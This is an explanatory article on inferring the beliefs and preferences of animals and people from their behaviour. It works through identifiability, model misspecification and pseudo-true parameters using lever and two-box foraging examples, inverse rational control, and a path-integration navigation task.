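# Fitting a rational agent model to behaviour: identifiability, misspecification and agents outside the model class

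## What fitting a rational agent model involves

Fitting a rational agent model means explaining the actions of a person, an animal or a machine by assuming that it acted sensibly given what it believed and wanted, and inferring those beliefs and wants from the actions. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all do this. For example, the review *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* notes that neuroscientists have studied how animals search for food mainly through optimality models, which set out what an animal should do to get the most from its surroundings.

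A summary of past choices covers only the conditions under which people made them, but someone who knows the reasons behind those choices can also work out what people would do under conditions that have never existed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the method in economics and machine learning, gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has varied the tax very little, so there is hardly any evidence of how people there would respond to a lower tax. A team of economists therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their choices and used them to calculate how the owners would buy and sell cars under other tax rates.

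Such a forecast depends on the inferred preferences being right. Researchers infer them by searching a family of possible agents for the one that best matches the recorded behaviour. But several agents in the family may match equally well, and the real agent may not be in the family. A very small example shows both problems.

### An animal at a lever

An animal sits next to a lever that opens a food box. The box sometimes holds food, but the animal cannot see whether it does. Pressing the lever takes effort. The animal repeatedly either presses the lever or leaves it alone, and a researcher records which.

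To explain the record, the researcher needs a reward function, which assigns a number to how much the animal values each outcome or action. Let a portion of food be worth r, a press be worth −c, and leaving the lever alone be worth 0. The researcher also needs the animal's belief state, which is its probability distribution over the things it cannot observe. With one box, the belief state is a single number p, the animal's estimate of the chance of food.

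The animal's belief about whether the box holds food depends on its internal model of the world, a set of assumptions that may be false. For example, it may assume that every press is a fresh draw with the same odds, or that food returns to an emptied box over time. Suppose the box holds food seven times in ten and pressing is as bad for the animal as losing 0.4 of a portion. If the animal puts the chance of food at 0.3, it expects to lose 0.1 of a portion by pressing, so it doesn't press, even though pressing would gain it 0.3 on average. Its behaviour is rational, since it is the best choice given what the animal believes, but suboptimal because that belief is wrong.

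*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) presents a method of the same name for inferring an agent's reward function and internal model together from its behaviour. The method is for agents that know how a task works but may have the wrong values for its parameters. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older machine learning method, infers a reward function and usually assumes that the agent has a correct model of its world.

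An agent that always took the better option would press every time or never, and real animals are not like that. Researchers therefore usually assume softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent takes better actions more often but not always. For the lever the rule is

P(press) = sigmoid((p × r − c) / T), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The animal expects to gain p × r − c from a press. The temperature T sets how often it takes the worse option. When T is near zero, the animal almost never does, and when T is very high, it presses about half the time whatever the odds.

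Wu and colleagues interpret the occasional worse choice in this formula as a further shortcoming of the agent. Rawat and Rust explain that economists instead assume the agent always takes the best action but responds to passing influences that the researcher cannot see. If those influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the resulting formula is exactly the same. A fitted temperature may therefore measure either the animal's carelessness or the unseen influences, and the formula fits the presses equally well in both cases.

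An agent model is a rule that turns beliefs, preferences and observations into probabilities of actions. In the lever example, each choice of p, c and T gives an agent model (r can stay at 1, as the unit). The model class is the set of agent models that the researcher allows, and theta usually denotes the list of adjustable numbers. The lever is an easy case because the animal weighs each press on its own. When an action affects what can happen later, the researcher has to replace p × r − c with all the reward the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The researcher also has to solve the agent's whole planning problem again for each theta that the search tries.

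The search usually uses maximum likelihood, which selects the theta that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose the animal pressed 73 times in 100. An agent that presses with probability q gives that record a log-likelihood of 73 ln q + 27 ln(1 − q), which peaks at q = 0.73. The log-likelihood is −58.3 at that peak and −69.3 at q = 0.5, so the record is roughly 60,000 times more probable under the agent with q = 0.73 than under one that presses half the time.

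### Two animals that press alike

Suppose two animals both have a temperature of 0.5. One believes that the chance of food is 0.7 and has an effort penalty of 0.2 per press. The other believes that the chance is 0.9 and has a penalty of 0.4. Each expects a net gain of 0.5 from a press, so each presses with probability sigmoid(1), or 0.73. The same is true of every other animal with this temperature whose believed chance of food exceeds its effort penalty by 0.5.

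With a million decisions, we could estimate the 0.73 to three decimal places, but the belief p and the cost c would remain as uncertain as before. A parameter is identifiable when different values of it always predict different distributions of behaviour, and in this experiment neither p nor c is identifiable. The failure is structural because it comes from the model and the experiment, so no amount of data would remove it.

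A different experiment can solve this problem. If the researcher doubles the portion, so that the food is worth 2 instead of 1, the first animal expects to gain 1.2 and presses with probability 0.92, while the hopeful one expects 1.4 and presses with probability 0.94. Belief and cost are now identifiable in principle. But 100 decisions with the double portion would give about 92 presses from one animal and 94 from the other, and chance alone moves such counts by two or three. This is called practical non-identifiability, where the parameters predict different behaviour but there are too few data to show it. In this case, 10,000 decisions would be enough to tell the animals apart.

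The analysis so far assumed that the temperature, T, is known. If the researcher has to infer T as well, the structural problem returns, and no range of portion sizes removes it. An animal with a belief of 0.35, a cost of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.25 presses exactly as often as one with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5 at every portion size, because halving all three numbers leaves the formula's result unchanged. Economists and computer scientists face the same problem on a larger scale. As Rawat and Rust put it, many reward functions can rationalise the same behaviour.

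The differences between these agents matter because the reason for inferring beliefs and costs was to predict behaviour under new conditions. The agents all predict the same presses in this experiment, but their predictions can differ in others. For example, the two animals that pressed alike for a single portion pressed differently when the portion doubled.

### An animal outside the class

Suppose now that the class no longer contains the right agent. A third animal assumes that food has a 0.15 chance of returning to an emptied box each minute and stays there once it returns. One minute after emptying the box, the animal estimates the chance of food at 0.15, and after twelve minutes at 0.86. With a cost of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.25, it presses with a probability of about 0.2 after one minute and about 0.8 after twelve.

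The researcher knows the cost and the temperature but has not thought of refilling, so they allow only agents whose belief stays constant. This model class is misspecified because it does not contain the process that produced the data. Maximum likelihood still gives an estimate. If half the recorded decisions come soon after emptying and half come later, the best-fitting constant agent presses with probability 0.5 and the fitted belief is 0.5, although the animal did not hold that belief at any of the recorded decisions.

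The sense in which 0.5 is best is exact. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model's probabilities g lie from the real ones f, by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over what really happens:

D(f, g) = Σ f(action) × ln( f(action) / g(action) ).

For a decision soon after emptying, this is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). By symmetry, the figure is the same for later decisions. Over 100 decisions the loss adds up to about 19 nats, so a typical record is about 200 million times more probable under the real process than under the best constant agent.

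As data accumulate, a candidate's average log-likelihood approaches a constant that depends only on the animal, minus the candidate's divergence. Raising the likelihood therefore lowers the divergence, and with unlimited data the fit arrives at the member of the class closest to the truth by this measure. Statisticians call this projecting the truth onto the class, and they call the closest member's parameter value the pseudo-true parameter. Geyer's lecture notes, *5601 Notes* (2013), explain that maximum likelihood estimates this parameter when the model is wrong.

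The result goes back to the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian fitting, which starts with probabilities over the members of the class and updates them on the data. He showed that the probability ends up on a limited set of parameter values, possibly more than one, and need not settle down within that set. Peter Huber proved in 1967 that the maximum likelihood estimate approaches a definite limit under very general conditions, even when the model is wrong. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, brought the results into one framework and interpreted the limit in terms of divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe.

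The lever example shows why Berk's warning about not settling down matters in practice. Suppose a Bayesian researcher considers only two agents, one that always presses with probability 0.2 and one that always presses with probability 0.8, and starts with even odds. Each press multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 agent by four, and each refusal divides them by four. If early and late moments come equally often and in random order, the third animal's presses and refusals are equally common on average, like heads and tails. After 100 decisions, it is not unusual for one to outnumber the other by ten, which puts the odds at about a million to one. The researcher is then almost certain of one wrong agent and, given enough further data, will at some point be almost certain of the other.

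### The same animal on a different schedule

Suppose now that 90% of the recorded decisions come soon after emptying. The best constant agent then presses with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the fitted belief falls from 0.5 to 0.24, although the animal has not changed. Two laboratories that studied the same animal on different schedules would therefore report different beliefs, one more optimistic than the other.

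*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) states the principle for straight lines fitted to curved data: "it matters where the approximation is made." The choice of situations affects how precise an estimate is and, if the model is wrong, also which quantity is estimated. In the lever example, the shift in schedule makes the wrong model class look better, reducing the average loss per decision from 0.193 to 0.073 nats. The constant agent now predicts the common decisions well and the rare ones badly, but the rare ones count for little in the average.

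The usual error bars do not reflect any of this. With 10,000 decisions split evenly between early and late, the standard error on the fitted belief is 0.005, so the researcher reports a belief between 0.49 and 0.51. More data would narrow the interval around the same number.

The textbook formula for standard errors assumes that the model class contains the true process. It uses only the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak (J in Geyer's notes). V is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations. It equals J if the model is right but may differ from J otherwise, and the variance of the estimate is then proportional to V/J². With several parameters this becomes J⁻¹VJ⁻¹, and the "sandwich estimator" is named for the V between two J's. Sandwich standard errors, White's best-known contribution, remain valid in large samples even if the model is wrong.

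Robust standard errors can differ greatly from ordinary ones. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear model of the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. For the share of industrial property, the ordinary standard error was 0.32 and the robust one was 0.59, enough to make an apparently solid effect doubtful. For median income, the robust error was smaller than the ordinary one, so the ordinary formula does not always understate the uncertainty.

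In the lever example, though, White's correction doesn't change the standard error. If early and late moments come in random order, V and J are equal, and the robust standard error is also 0.005. That figure correctly measures how precisely the researcher knows the pseudo-true belief, but not whether the animal holds it. David Freedman raised this objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), arguing that the correction hardly matters if the model is nearly right, and that if the model is badly wrong, its parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. Buja and colleagues would agree that the parameters are descriptive statistics but defend their use, since the slope of the best straight line through a curve can be worth knowing. That defence seems weaker for agent models, because someone who reports an animal's belief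 wants to know what the animal expects, and an average over the experimenter's timetable is a poor guide to that.

### Precise and wrong

Researchers often simplify a model when the data cannot separate its parameters. For the two animals that pressed alike, one could assume that each press lowers utility by 0.2. The belief then becomes identifiable, with an estimate of 0.7 and an error bar that shrinks as the record grows. But if the animal was the hopeful one, the correct value is 0.9. With a single portion size, no test on the presses could reveal the mistake, because the simplified model fits them perfectly.

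Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, show the same thing in biology, where the agents are cells and the statistics are identical. A common model of a growing population has one parameter for the growth rate at low density and another for how crowding slows growth. The two are hard to tell apart from data, so biologists commonly fix the form of the crowding term, which then gives a precise estimate of the growth rate.

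To test how far such precision can be trusted, the three researchers simulated cells spreading over a dish with a strip scraped clear, using a true growth rate of 1 per day. They fitted the standard growth curve to the overall density, ignoring where the cells were in the dish. With 200 measurements at each time point, the estimated growth rate was 0.693, with a 95% interval from 0.689 to 0.697. With a narrower cleared strip and the same kind of cells, the estimate was 0.913, with an interval from 0.909 to 0.918. Anyone comparing the two dishes would have found a highly significant difference in growth rate, even though the cells were the same.

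Browning and colleagues also tried a wider model class, in which the crowding term could take any reasonably smooth shape. The intervals became more than ten times as wide, at 0.91 to 1.05 for one dish and 0.95 to 1.11 for the other, and both contain the true value. Browning and colleagues warn that researchers can easily miss a simple model's poor fit when they have data from only one starting condition.

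### Three questions for any fitted agent

If the model class contains the animal and the parameter is identifiable, a fitted belief of 0.5 is the animal's belief, up to sampling error. If several values fit equally well, the fitted value is one of them, chosen by an assumption or by where the search happened to start. If the class does not contain the animal, the fitted value is the pseudo-true value, and its meaning depends on the experiment's schedule as well as on the animal.

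Sorting the lever decisions by time since the last meal reveals the misfit. Among 100 early decisions, the constant agent predicts 50 presses, give or take five, but the animal makes about 20. Repeating the experiment on another schedule would also work, because the fitted belief would change when it should stay the same. Both checks require the researcher to suspect that time matters, or at least to have recorded it. Total press counts do not reveal the misfit, because the constant agent reproduces them exactly. Neither do the tests White proposed, which compare V with J, because the two are equal here.

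In the lever example, the researcher could widen the class to include the false assumption by letting the believed chance of food after n minutes be m × (1 − (1 − h)^n), where h is the assumed chance of a refill in each minute and m is the level that the belief approaches. Setting h to 1 gives the constant agent, and setting m to 1 and h to 0.15 gives the real animal. The wider class fits, but the animal's behaviour still doesn't determine p and r separately, because only their product enters the formula. An animal that is sure the box is always full, but cares less about food after a meal, could press at exactly the same rates. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need a new experiment, such as feeding the animal by hand, which reduces its hunger without changing its beliefs about the box.

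## The forager and the two food boxes

The animal at the lever had one box and weighed each press on its own. Wu and colleagues designed inverse rational control for a harder problem, in which an animal has two food boxes and has to plan ahead. They tested the method on simulations of the animal. Since they had set its beliefs and preferences, they could check whether the method recovered them.

The simulated animal can be at box 1, at box 2 or at a resting place between them. At each time step it can stay, move, or press the button on the nearest box. Food appears in an empty box with one fixed probability per step and disappears from a full box with another. The animal cannot see into the boxes, though in a revised version of the task each box has a colour cue that gives an unreliable hint about whether it holds food. Rewards and penalties are measured in portions of food. In the original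 version, the animal loses 0.3 for each press and 0.4 for moving from one box to the other, and gains 0.05 for resting in the middle, which represents the small benefit of grooming.

### From hidden food to beliefs about food

Computer scientists call this kind of task a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of that state. Here, the animal knows where it is but not what the boxes contain.

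A POMDP is awkward to solve directly because the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. The standard remedy is to replace that history with the belief state. If two histories leave the animal in the same place with the same beliefs about the boxes, the same action is best after both. The animal can therefore plan as if its belief were the state of the world, and nothing in this new problem is hidden from it because it has access to its own belief.

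Let g be the probability that food appears in an empty box during one step, and d the probability that it disappears from a full one. If the animal thinks a box is full with probability b and receives no new evidence, its belief one step later is

b′ = g + (1 − g − d) × b.

A press sets the belief to 0 whether or not there was food, because the animal has either eaten the food or found that there was none. With g = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the belief then rises to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 over the next three steps. It reaches 0.63 after ten steps and levels off at g / (g + d), or 0.91. This is the refilling curve from the lever example, with h = g + d and m = g / (g + d).

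The values of g and d in this formula are the animal's own assumptions, which may be false. In the revised simulation, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step in one box and 0.10 in the other, but the animal assumed 0.20 and 0.15. It also assumed that food disappeared less often than it did. Even if food never disappeared and the animal knew this, it would put the chance of food in the first box at 59% four steps after a press, when the real chance would be 48%.

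To choose an action, the animal compares the total reward that it expects to follow from each one. The value of action a at belief b is

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + δ × (the average, over possible next beliefs b′, of the highest Q(b′, a′)),

where R is the immediate reward and δ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Wu and colleagues solved this equation by dividing the belief about each box into a limited number of bins. They thought coarse bins realistic, since an animal would find it difficult to tell 70% confidence from 80%. In the solution, the animal rests while neither box looks promising, sets off when food in either one becomes likely enough, and heads for the box with the higher expected value.

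### Working back from actions to beliefs

The researcher has to infer theta, which consists of the two appearance rates and two disappearance rates that the animal assumes, plus its grooming reward and its costs of travelling and pressing. If the animal always took the best action, its predicted action would stay the same over a range of theta and then switch abruptly, so the likelihood would have no slope to guide the search. Softmax choice solves this problem because a small change in theta slightly changes the probabilities of the actions. At the simulation's temperature of 0.2, an action worth 0.2 of a portion more than another is 2.7 times as likely. Wu and colleagues could calculate how much the probabilities change with theta from a set of linear equations.

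The researcher also cannot see the belief behind each action. Wu and colleagues dealt with this through expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables, which alternates between two steps:

- The expectation step starts from a guess at theta and calculates how probable each belief was at each moment, given the whole record of actions and observations. Later actions count as evidence too. If the animal walks to box 2 and presses, it probably already had some confidence in box 2 when it set off.
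- The maximisation step holds those probabilities fixed and adjusts theta to make the actions and the changes in belief as probable as possible. The assumed rates affect both, because they control how beliefs change and how much the animal expects to gain by acting on them. The costs affect only the actions.

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the search can stop at a local peak that is not the highest. The method estimates theta and also produces a probability distribution over the animal's belief at each moment, which Wu and colleagues call "an experimenter's posterior over the agent's subjective posterior".

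### How well the method recovered the simulated animal

Wu and colleagues gave the method 5,000 time steps of behaviour. For the animal with false assumptions, the search ended close to the peak of the likelihood, and the reconstructed beliefs correlated strongly with the animal's actual beliefs. A short conference version, *Inverse POMDP* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), gives exact figures for an easier case, in which the animal assumed the correct rates.

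| Parameter | Simulated animal | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that food appears, box 1 | 0.10 | 0.1225 |
| Chance that food appears, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.1256 |
| Chance that food disappears, box 1 | 0.01 | 0.0077 |
| Chance that food disappears, box 2 | 0.01 | 0.0124 |
| Grooming reward | 0.05 | 0.0360 |
| Cost of one travelling step | 0.20 | 0.2080 |
| Cost of a press | 0.30 | 0.4424 |

The estimated travel cost is within 4% of the correct value. The estimated rates and grooming reward are off by 20% to 30%, and the estimated cost of a press is off by almost half. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to the limited data and expect them to shrink as the record grows.

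The errors also partly offset one another. The estimates of both appearance rates were too high, which alone would make the fitted animal too eager to press, but the estimated cost of pressing was also too high, which makes it press less. Wu and colleagues note in their revised version that a higher cost of pressing compensates for expecting food to appear more often and last longer. The hopeful animal at the lever, which expected more food but minded the effort more, was hard to tell from its rival for the same reason. The problem is easier with the boxes because the animal's belief changes as it waits, while the cost of a press stays the same. With a long enough record, the timing of the presses should therefore separate the effects of belief and cost.

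The simulated animals came from the same model class that Wu and colleagues then searched, so the correct model was always among the candidates. Recovering the parameters under these conditions shows that the algorithm works and that the parameters are at least roughly identifiable, but it doesn't show what would happen with an animal outside the class. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), which presents a later version of the method for tasks with continuous movement, raised a similar concern. The reviewer wrote that, for neuroscience, recovering parameters from synthetic data is "a necessary first step, but not a sufficient one", and also wanted to see whether the method predicted held-out behaviour better than earlier models did.

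An animal that believes food returns exactly eight steps after a press would be outside the model class. Its belief that food is present stays at 0 for seven steps and then jumps to 1, whereas in the model class the belief rises fastest just after a press and then levels off, whatever the values of g and d. In a simple case, there is one box, food never disappears, the press cost is 0.5, the temperature is 0.1, and the animal evaluates each press separately. If the researcher knows everything except g, maximum likelihood gives a pseudo-true value of about 0.07, which does not correspond to anything the animal believes.

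### Letting the fitted agent forage

One way to look for such a misfit is to simulate the fitted agent and compare its behaviour with the original record, preferably on statistics that the fit did not target. Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check when the simulations cover the whole range of parameter values that are plausible under a Bayesian fit. Wu and colleagues did a simpler version, using their single best estimate of the parameters to simulate a second animal. They compared it with the original simulated animal on actions, time spent at each location, intervals between presses and intervals between journeys. The two animals were similar on all four measures.

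Similar totals are weak evidence of a good fit, as in the lever example. The intervals are a better test because they depend on how the belief changes over time. In the timer example, the animal presses about once every eight steps and the fitted agent about once every seven, a difference that a researcher might overlook. But about 95% of the animal's intervals are exactly eight steps long, compared with only 16% of the fitted agent's, most of which are between five and eleven steps. A histogram of the intervals would make the misfit obvious.

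Passing the check doesn't show that the parameters are right. The second simulated animal had a press cost of 0.44 instead of 0.30, and its behaviour still resembled the first animal's on every measure. Parameters that trade off against each other in the fit will usually trade off in the simulated behaviour too.

### Looking for the beliefs in a neural network

In *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), Wu, Pitkow and three colleagues also used the activity of the agent's neurons as evidence, with an artificial neural network in place of a brain. According to Pitkow's abstract for a talk on the seminar site World Wide, they trained the network on a generalised foraging task, inferred its "rational thoughts" from its behaviour, and then looked for those thoughts in its activity.

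*How the Brain Might Work* (Pitkow and Angelaki, 2017) defines the three parts of the comparison. Encoding is the relationship between what the senses receive and the pattern of neural activity. Recoding is the transformation of one pattern into the next, and decoding is the use of the activity to produce actions. For the foraging task, a researcher can first look for a pattern of activity that tracks the fitted belief about a box. If the network computes that belief, the pattern should change from one step to the next as the belief formula requires, and the network's actions should depend on the pattern as the fitted policy requires. Pitkow said in Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* that if the modelled thoughts and their neural representation change in parallel, researchers can be more confident that they have captured the computation.

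In the 2020 tests, the method recovered the simulated agents' internal models and reward functions. The researchers also recovered the dynamics of the neural activity that represented the task.

Neural recordings can in principle separate some agents that are hard to distinguish from behaviour. If two candidate agents assume different rates, their beliefs usually rise at different speeds after a press, and the recordings may show which speed is right. The level of the belief is harder to determine. If the researcher estimates the belief by regression, the regression can rescale the neural signal to fit, so the same neurons would match a belief that levels off at 0.9 and one that rises equally fast but levels off at 0.7. A network that has learned the researchers' own foraging task is also a fairly easy test, because its training pushes it towards the kind of solution that the model class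 describes, whereas an animal brings habits and expectations from elsewhere.

### If the animal thinks the boxes are linked

Wu and colleagues also propose widening the class to include animals that are wrong about the structure of the task as well as its numbers. For example, an animal might wrongly believe that the two boxes tend to be full together, or that the rates change over time. Wu and colleagues did not run either extension, but the first needs only one new parameter in its simplest form.

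Let ρ be the correlation the animal assumes between the contents of the boxes, and let p be the chance it initially gives each box of being full. If it finds food in box 1, the chance it gives box 2 of being full rises to p + ρ(1 − p). If it finds box 1 empty, that chance falls to p − ρp. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the two values are 0.8 and 0.3. The boxes are in fact independent, so an animal with a correct model has ρ = 0 and stays at 0.6 whatever it finds.

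This changes where the animal goes next. Travelling to box 2 and pressing subtracts a total of 0.7 from the animal's utility, and staying put subtracts nothing. If the animal considers only that one trip, compares it with staying put, and has a temperature of 0.2, it sets off with probability 0.62 after finding food and 0.12 after finding none. An animal that thinks the boxes are independent sets off with probability 0.38 in both cases.

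In the original class, a press sets the belief about box 1 to 0 whatever the animal finds, and does not change the belief about box 2. Every agent in the class should therefore behave the same way after a successful press as after an unsuccessful one, if its beliefs about box 2 are the same. A researcher can test this by splitting the record according to what the animal found.

To compare the two classes formally, the researcher fits both. The narrower class is nested in the wider one, with ρ fixed at 0, so the wider class always fits at least as well. If the true value of ρ is 0 and the record is long, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and a gain above 1.92 nats would arise by chance one time in twenty. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, requires a gain of half the logarithm of the number of observations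 for each extra parameter, or about 4.3 nats for 5,000 time steps. The researcher can also fit both classes to part of the record and see which better predicts the rest.

For the animal with ρ = 0.5, 100 openings of box 1, half of them successful, would give an expected gain of about 14 nats, which is decisive by any of these standards. If ρ were only 0.1, the gain would be less than 1 nat, and the researcher would need several hundred openings to detect the superstition.

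A large gain still would not prove that the animal believes in a correlation. Eating might make it less hungry, so that it sets off for box 2 less often after finding food. If the model has no parameter for hunger, this may show up as a negative ρ. Looking at other decisions would help distinguish the two explanations, since a less hungry animal should also be slower to return to box 1, whereas the assumed correlation changes its belief about box 2.

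### If the animal thinks the rates drift

If an animal expects the rates to change, its belief state must also include each box's current rate. In a simple version, the animal thinks each box is either rich, with a 0.2 chance of food appearing at each step, or poor, with a chance of 0.05. Let v be the chance the animal assigns to a box switching between rich and poor at each step. The original agent is the special case in which v is 0 and the animal is certain from the start whether each box is rich or poor.

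Suppose an animal thinks a box is equally likely to be rich or poor, and opens it four steps after its last press. If food never disappears, a rich box would contain food 59% of the time and a poor one 19%. Finding food raises the animal's probability that the box is rich to 76%, and finding none lowers it to 33%. If v is small, the animal will then put the chance of food after another four steps at 49% if it found food the first time, and at 32% if it did not.

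Good luck at box 1 therefore makes this animal return to box 1 sooner, whereas an animal that assumes a correlation becomes more willing to try box 2. An animal that is unsure of a fixed rate would also respond to its luck at first, but less and less as it learned. If v is above 0, recent outcomes keep their influence however long the session lasts. Researchers therefore need long sessions with truly fixed rates to tell these two animals apart. The chi-squared threshold also needs care, because v cannot be negative and the special case, v = 0, lies at the edge of its range. Researchers can get a more reliable threshold by simulating many records from the fixed-rate agent, fitting both classes to each one and measuring how large a gain in fit arises by chance.

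Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, widened the model class in another way for a real monkey foraging among three boxes. They assumed that the monkey had already learned a correct internal model but allowed it to switch between three policies during the session, and they report that its strategy changed over time. A monkey that expected drifting rates might behave similarly, because a run of bad luck would change how it foraged even if its policy stayed the same. Separating these explanations would require fitting the same data with an agent that expects drifting rates.

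### Limits on thinking

The simulated forager may have false beliefs, but it reasons well from them, updating by Bayes' rule and taking account of the whole future when it plans. Pitkow and Angelaki argue that brains cannot, in general, do this kind of inference exactly. In their example, representing every possible joint distribution over 100 variables, with ten levels for each, would take 10^100 neurons, more than the number of particles in the visible universe. The two-box task is far simpler, but an animal that relies on shortcuts elsewhere may use them here too.

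Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) include such limits in the model class of their method, inverse bounded rational control. Their agent can update its beliefs in a biased way and is penalised for the information it processes. The researcher infers the bias and the size of the penalty from behaviour, along with the model's other unknowns.

A common way to represent a cost of planning is to charge the agent for departing from a default policy π₀. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λ × D(π, π₀), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ is the price. Its best policy is then

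π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

If the default policy treats all actions alike, this is exactly softmax choice with temperature λ. The temperature could already stand for carelessness or for influences that the researcher cannot see, and now it could also stand for how hard thinking is for the animal.

Limits on inference raise a similar problem. Suppose the colour cue is right 80% of the time. An ideal reasoner who sees the colour for "full" multiplies the odds of food by four. A limited reasoner might give the cue only half its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale) and multiply the odds by two. An ideal reasoner who wrongly thought the cue was right only two times in three would do the same. Because the two would behave identically, a researcher could not distinguish a limit on reasoning from a false belief about the cue without intervening, for example by giving the animal long experience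 of how often the cue is right. That should correct a false belief but might not remove a limit on reasoning.

### Whether any behaviour could count as irrational

Pitkow defines rational behaviour as behaviour that is optimal for the wrong model. In an interview, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), he said that an action without a reason is irrational by definition, but that "it could be just that we didn't find the right reason". An animal that acts strangely in a laboratory might be doing what would work well in the wild, or the best it can with 100 neurons. Pitkow thinks the right assumptions might explain every apparent irrationality, though he says researchers would have to push hard to find them.

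The obvious objection to this attitude is that if researchers may add another belief, preference or limit whenever a fit fails, no experiment can count against the assumption of rationality. Any sequence of actions is optimal for some conceivable agent, such as one that values performing exactly that sequence.

The objection succeeds against the general claim that the animal is rational in some way, because that claim predicts nothing, but it is much weaker against a model class that researchers specify in advance. The original two-box class implies, for example, that a successful press and an unsuccessful one have the same effect on what the animal does next, and a real animal's behaviour could easily contradict that. If researchers then explain the failure by adding a correlation to the animal's beliefs, they need new data to test the addition, preferably from an experiment where the added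 belief would affect behaviour.

Medical Xpress (2010) reported an experiment of this kind with people. Green, Kersten and Schrater studied participants who chose as if independent outcomes depended on one another. A fully rational computer learner with similar false beliefs behaved in much the same way. When the researchers changed the context of the task so that participants understood that the outcomes were independent, all of them switched to the right choices. If they had kept choosing as before, that would have been evidence against the false-belief explanation. Researchers cannot explain independence to a monkey, but they could make its two boxes visibly separate and see whether it still goes to one after finding food in the other.

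## Steering to a target that has vanished

Neuroscientists have also studied the beliefs of real people and monkeys, using a task called catching fireflies. A target, the firefly, appears briefly on the ground of a virtual world and then vanishes. The subject steers with a joystick and stops where they think the target was. In *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022), a monkey received a drop of juice if it stopped within 0.6 metres of the target's centre.

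The ground consists of small triangles that each last about a quarter of a second, so none of them can serve as a landmark. As the subject moves, the triangles stream past. This optic flow shows how fast the subject is moving and turning, but not where they are. To know their position, they have to keep adding up their movements, which neuroscientists call path integration.

Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias in Visual Path Integration*, found that people steering to a vanished target generally travelled past it and turned too far.

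### A slow world or a leaky memory

Someone who goes too far has probably underestimated how far they have gone. One possible reason is that they expect to move slowly. Optic flow is an unreliable guide to speed, so a rational person combines it with what they expected beforehand. If the expectation is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σp, and the error in reading the optic flow has standard deviation σm, the best estimate is

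estimated speed = w × measured speed, where w = σp² / (σp² + σm²).

If σp is three times σm, then w is 0.9. The person thinks they have covered 0.9 metres for every metre they travel, so if the target is 4 metres away, they stop after 4.44 metres.

Another possibility is that people estimate their speed correctly but lose part of the running total. *Viewpoint oscillation improves the perception of distance travelled in static observers* uses an equation of this kind from Lappe and colleagues, in which the person keeps track of the distance D that remains:

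dD/dx = −αD − k.

Here x is the distance moved, k is the sensory gain (1 for an ideal observer) and α is the rate of the leak. This leak makes D shrink too quickly, so the person stops early. A leak can explain overshooting only if it acts on the distance already covered, L, so that dL/dx = k − αL. According to *Leaky Integration (And Proactive Memory Distortion) In Non-Visual Path Integration*, Lappe and colleagues proposed in 2006 that both leaks occur.

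With α at 0.048 per metre and k at 1, the leaky memory gives the same error as the slow-speed prior for a target 4 metres away. The two explanations differ at other distances:

| Distance to target | Stopping point with the slow-speed prior | Stopping point with the leaky memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.2 m | 2.1 m |
| 4 m | 4.4 m | 4.4 m |
| 6 m | 6.7 m | 7.1 m |
| 12 m | 13.3 m | 17.9 m |

Beyond about 21 metres, the person with the leaky memory would never stop, because the total would leak away as fast as it grew.

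Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tested both explanations with a model of a person who tries to maximise expected reward. The slow-speed prior explained the subjects' errors better than the leak did. The model also predicted that over long distances people would stop short of the target instead of overshooting it, and a further experiment confirmed this.

The reversal happens because uncertainty about position builds up along the way. Suppose the standard deviation of a person's belief about their position, in metres, is 0.02 times the square of the distance they think they have covered. That is 0.3 metres after 4 metres, but 8 metres after 20. If the target is small and 20 metres away, stopping at a believed distance of 20 metres would centre the belief on the target, but the belief would be so spread out that little of it fell there. Stopping at a believed distance of 17 metres makes reward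 about 20% more likely. Since this person also underestimates their speed by 10%, they will actually have gone 18.9 metres, which is too short. For a target 4 metres away, the uncertainty hardly matters, and they go too far, stopping at 4.4 metres.

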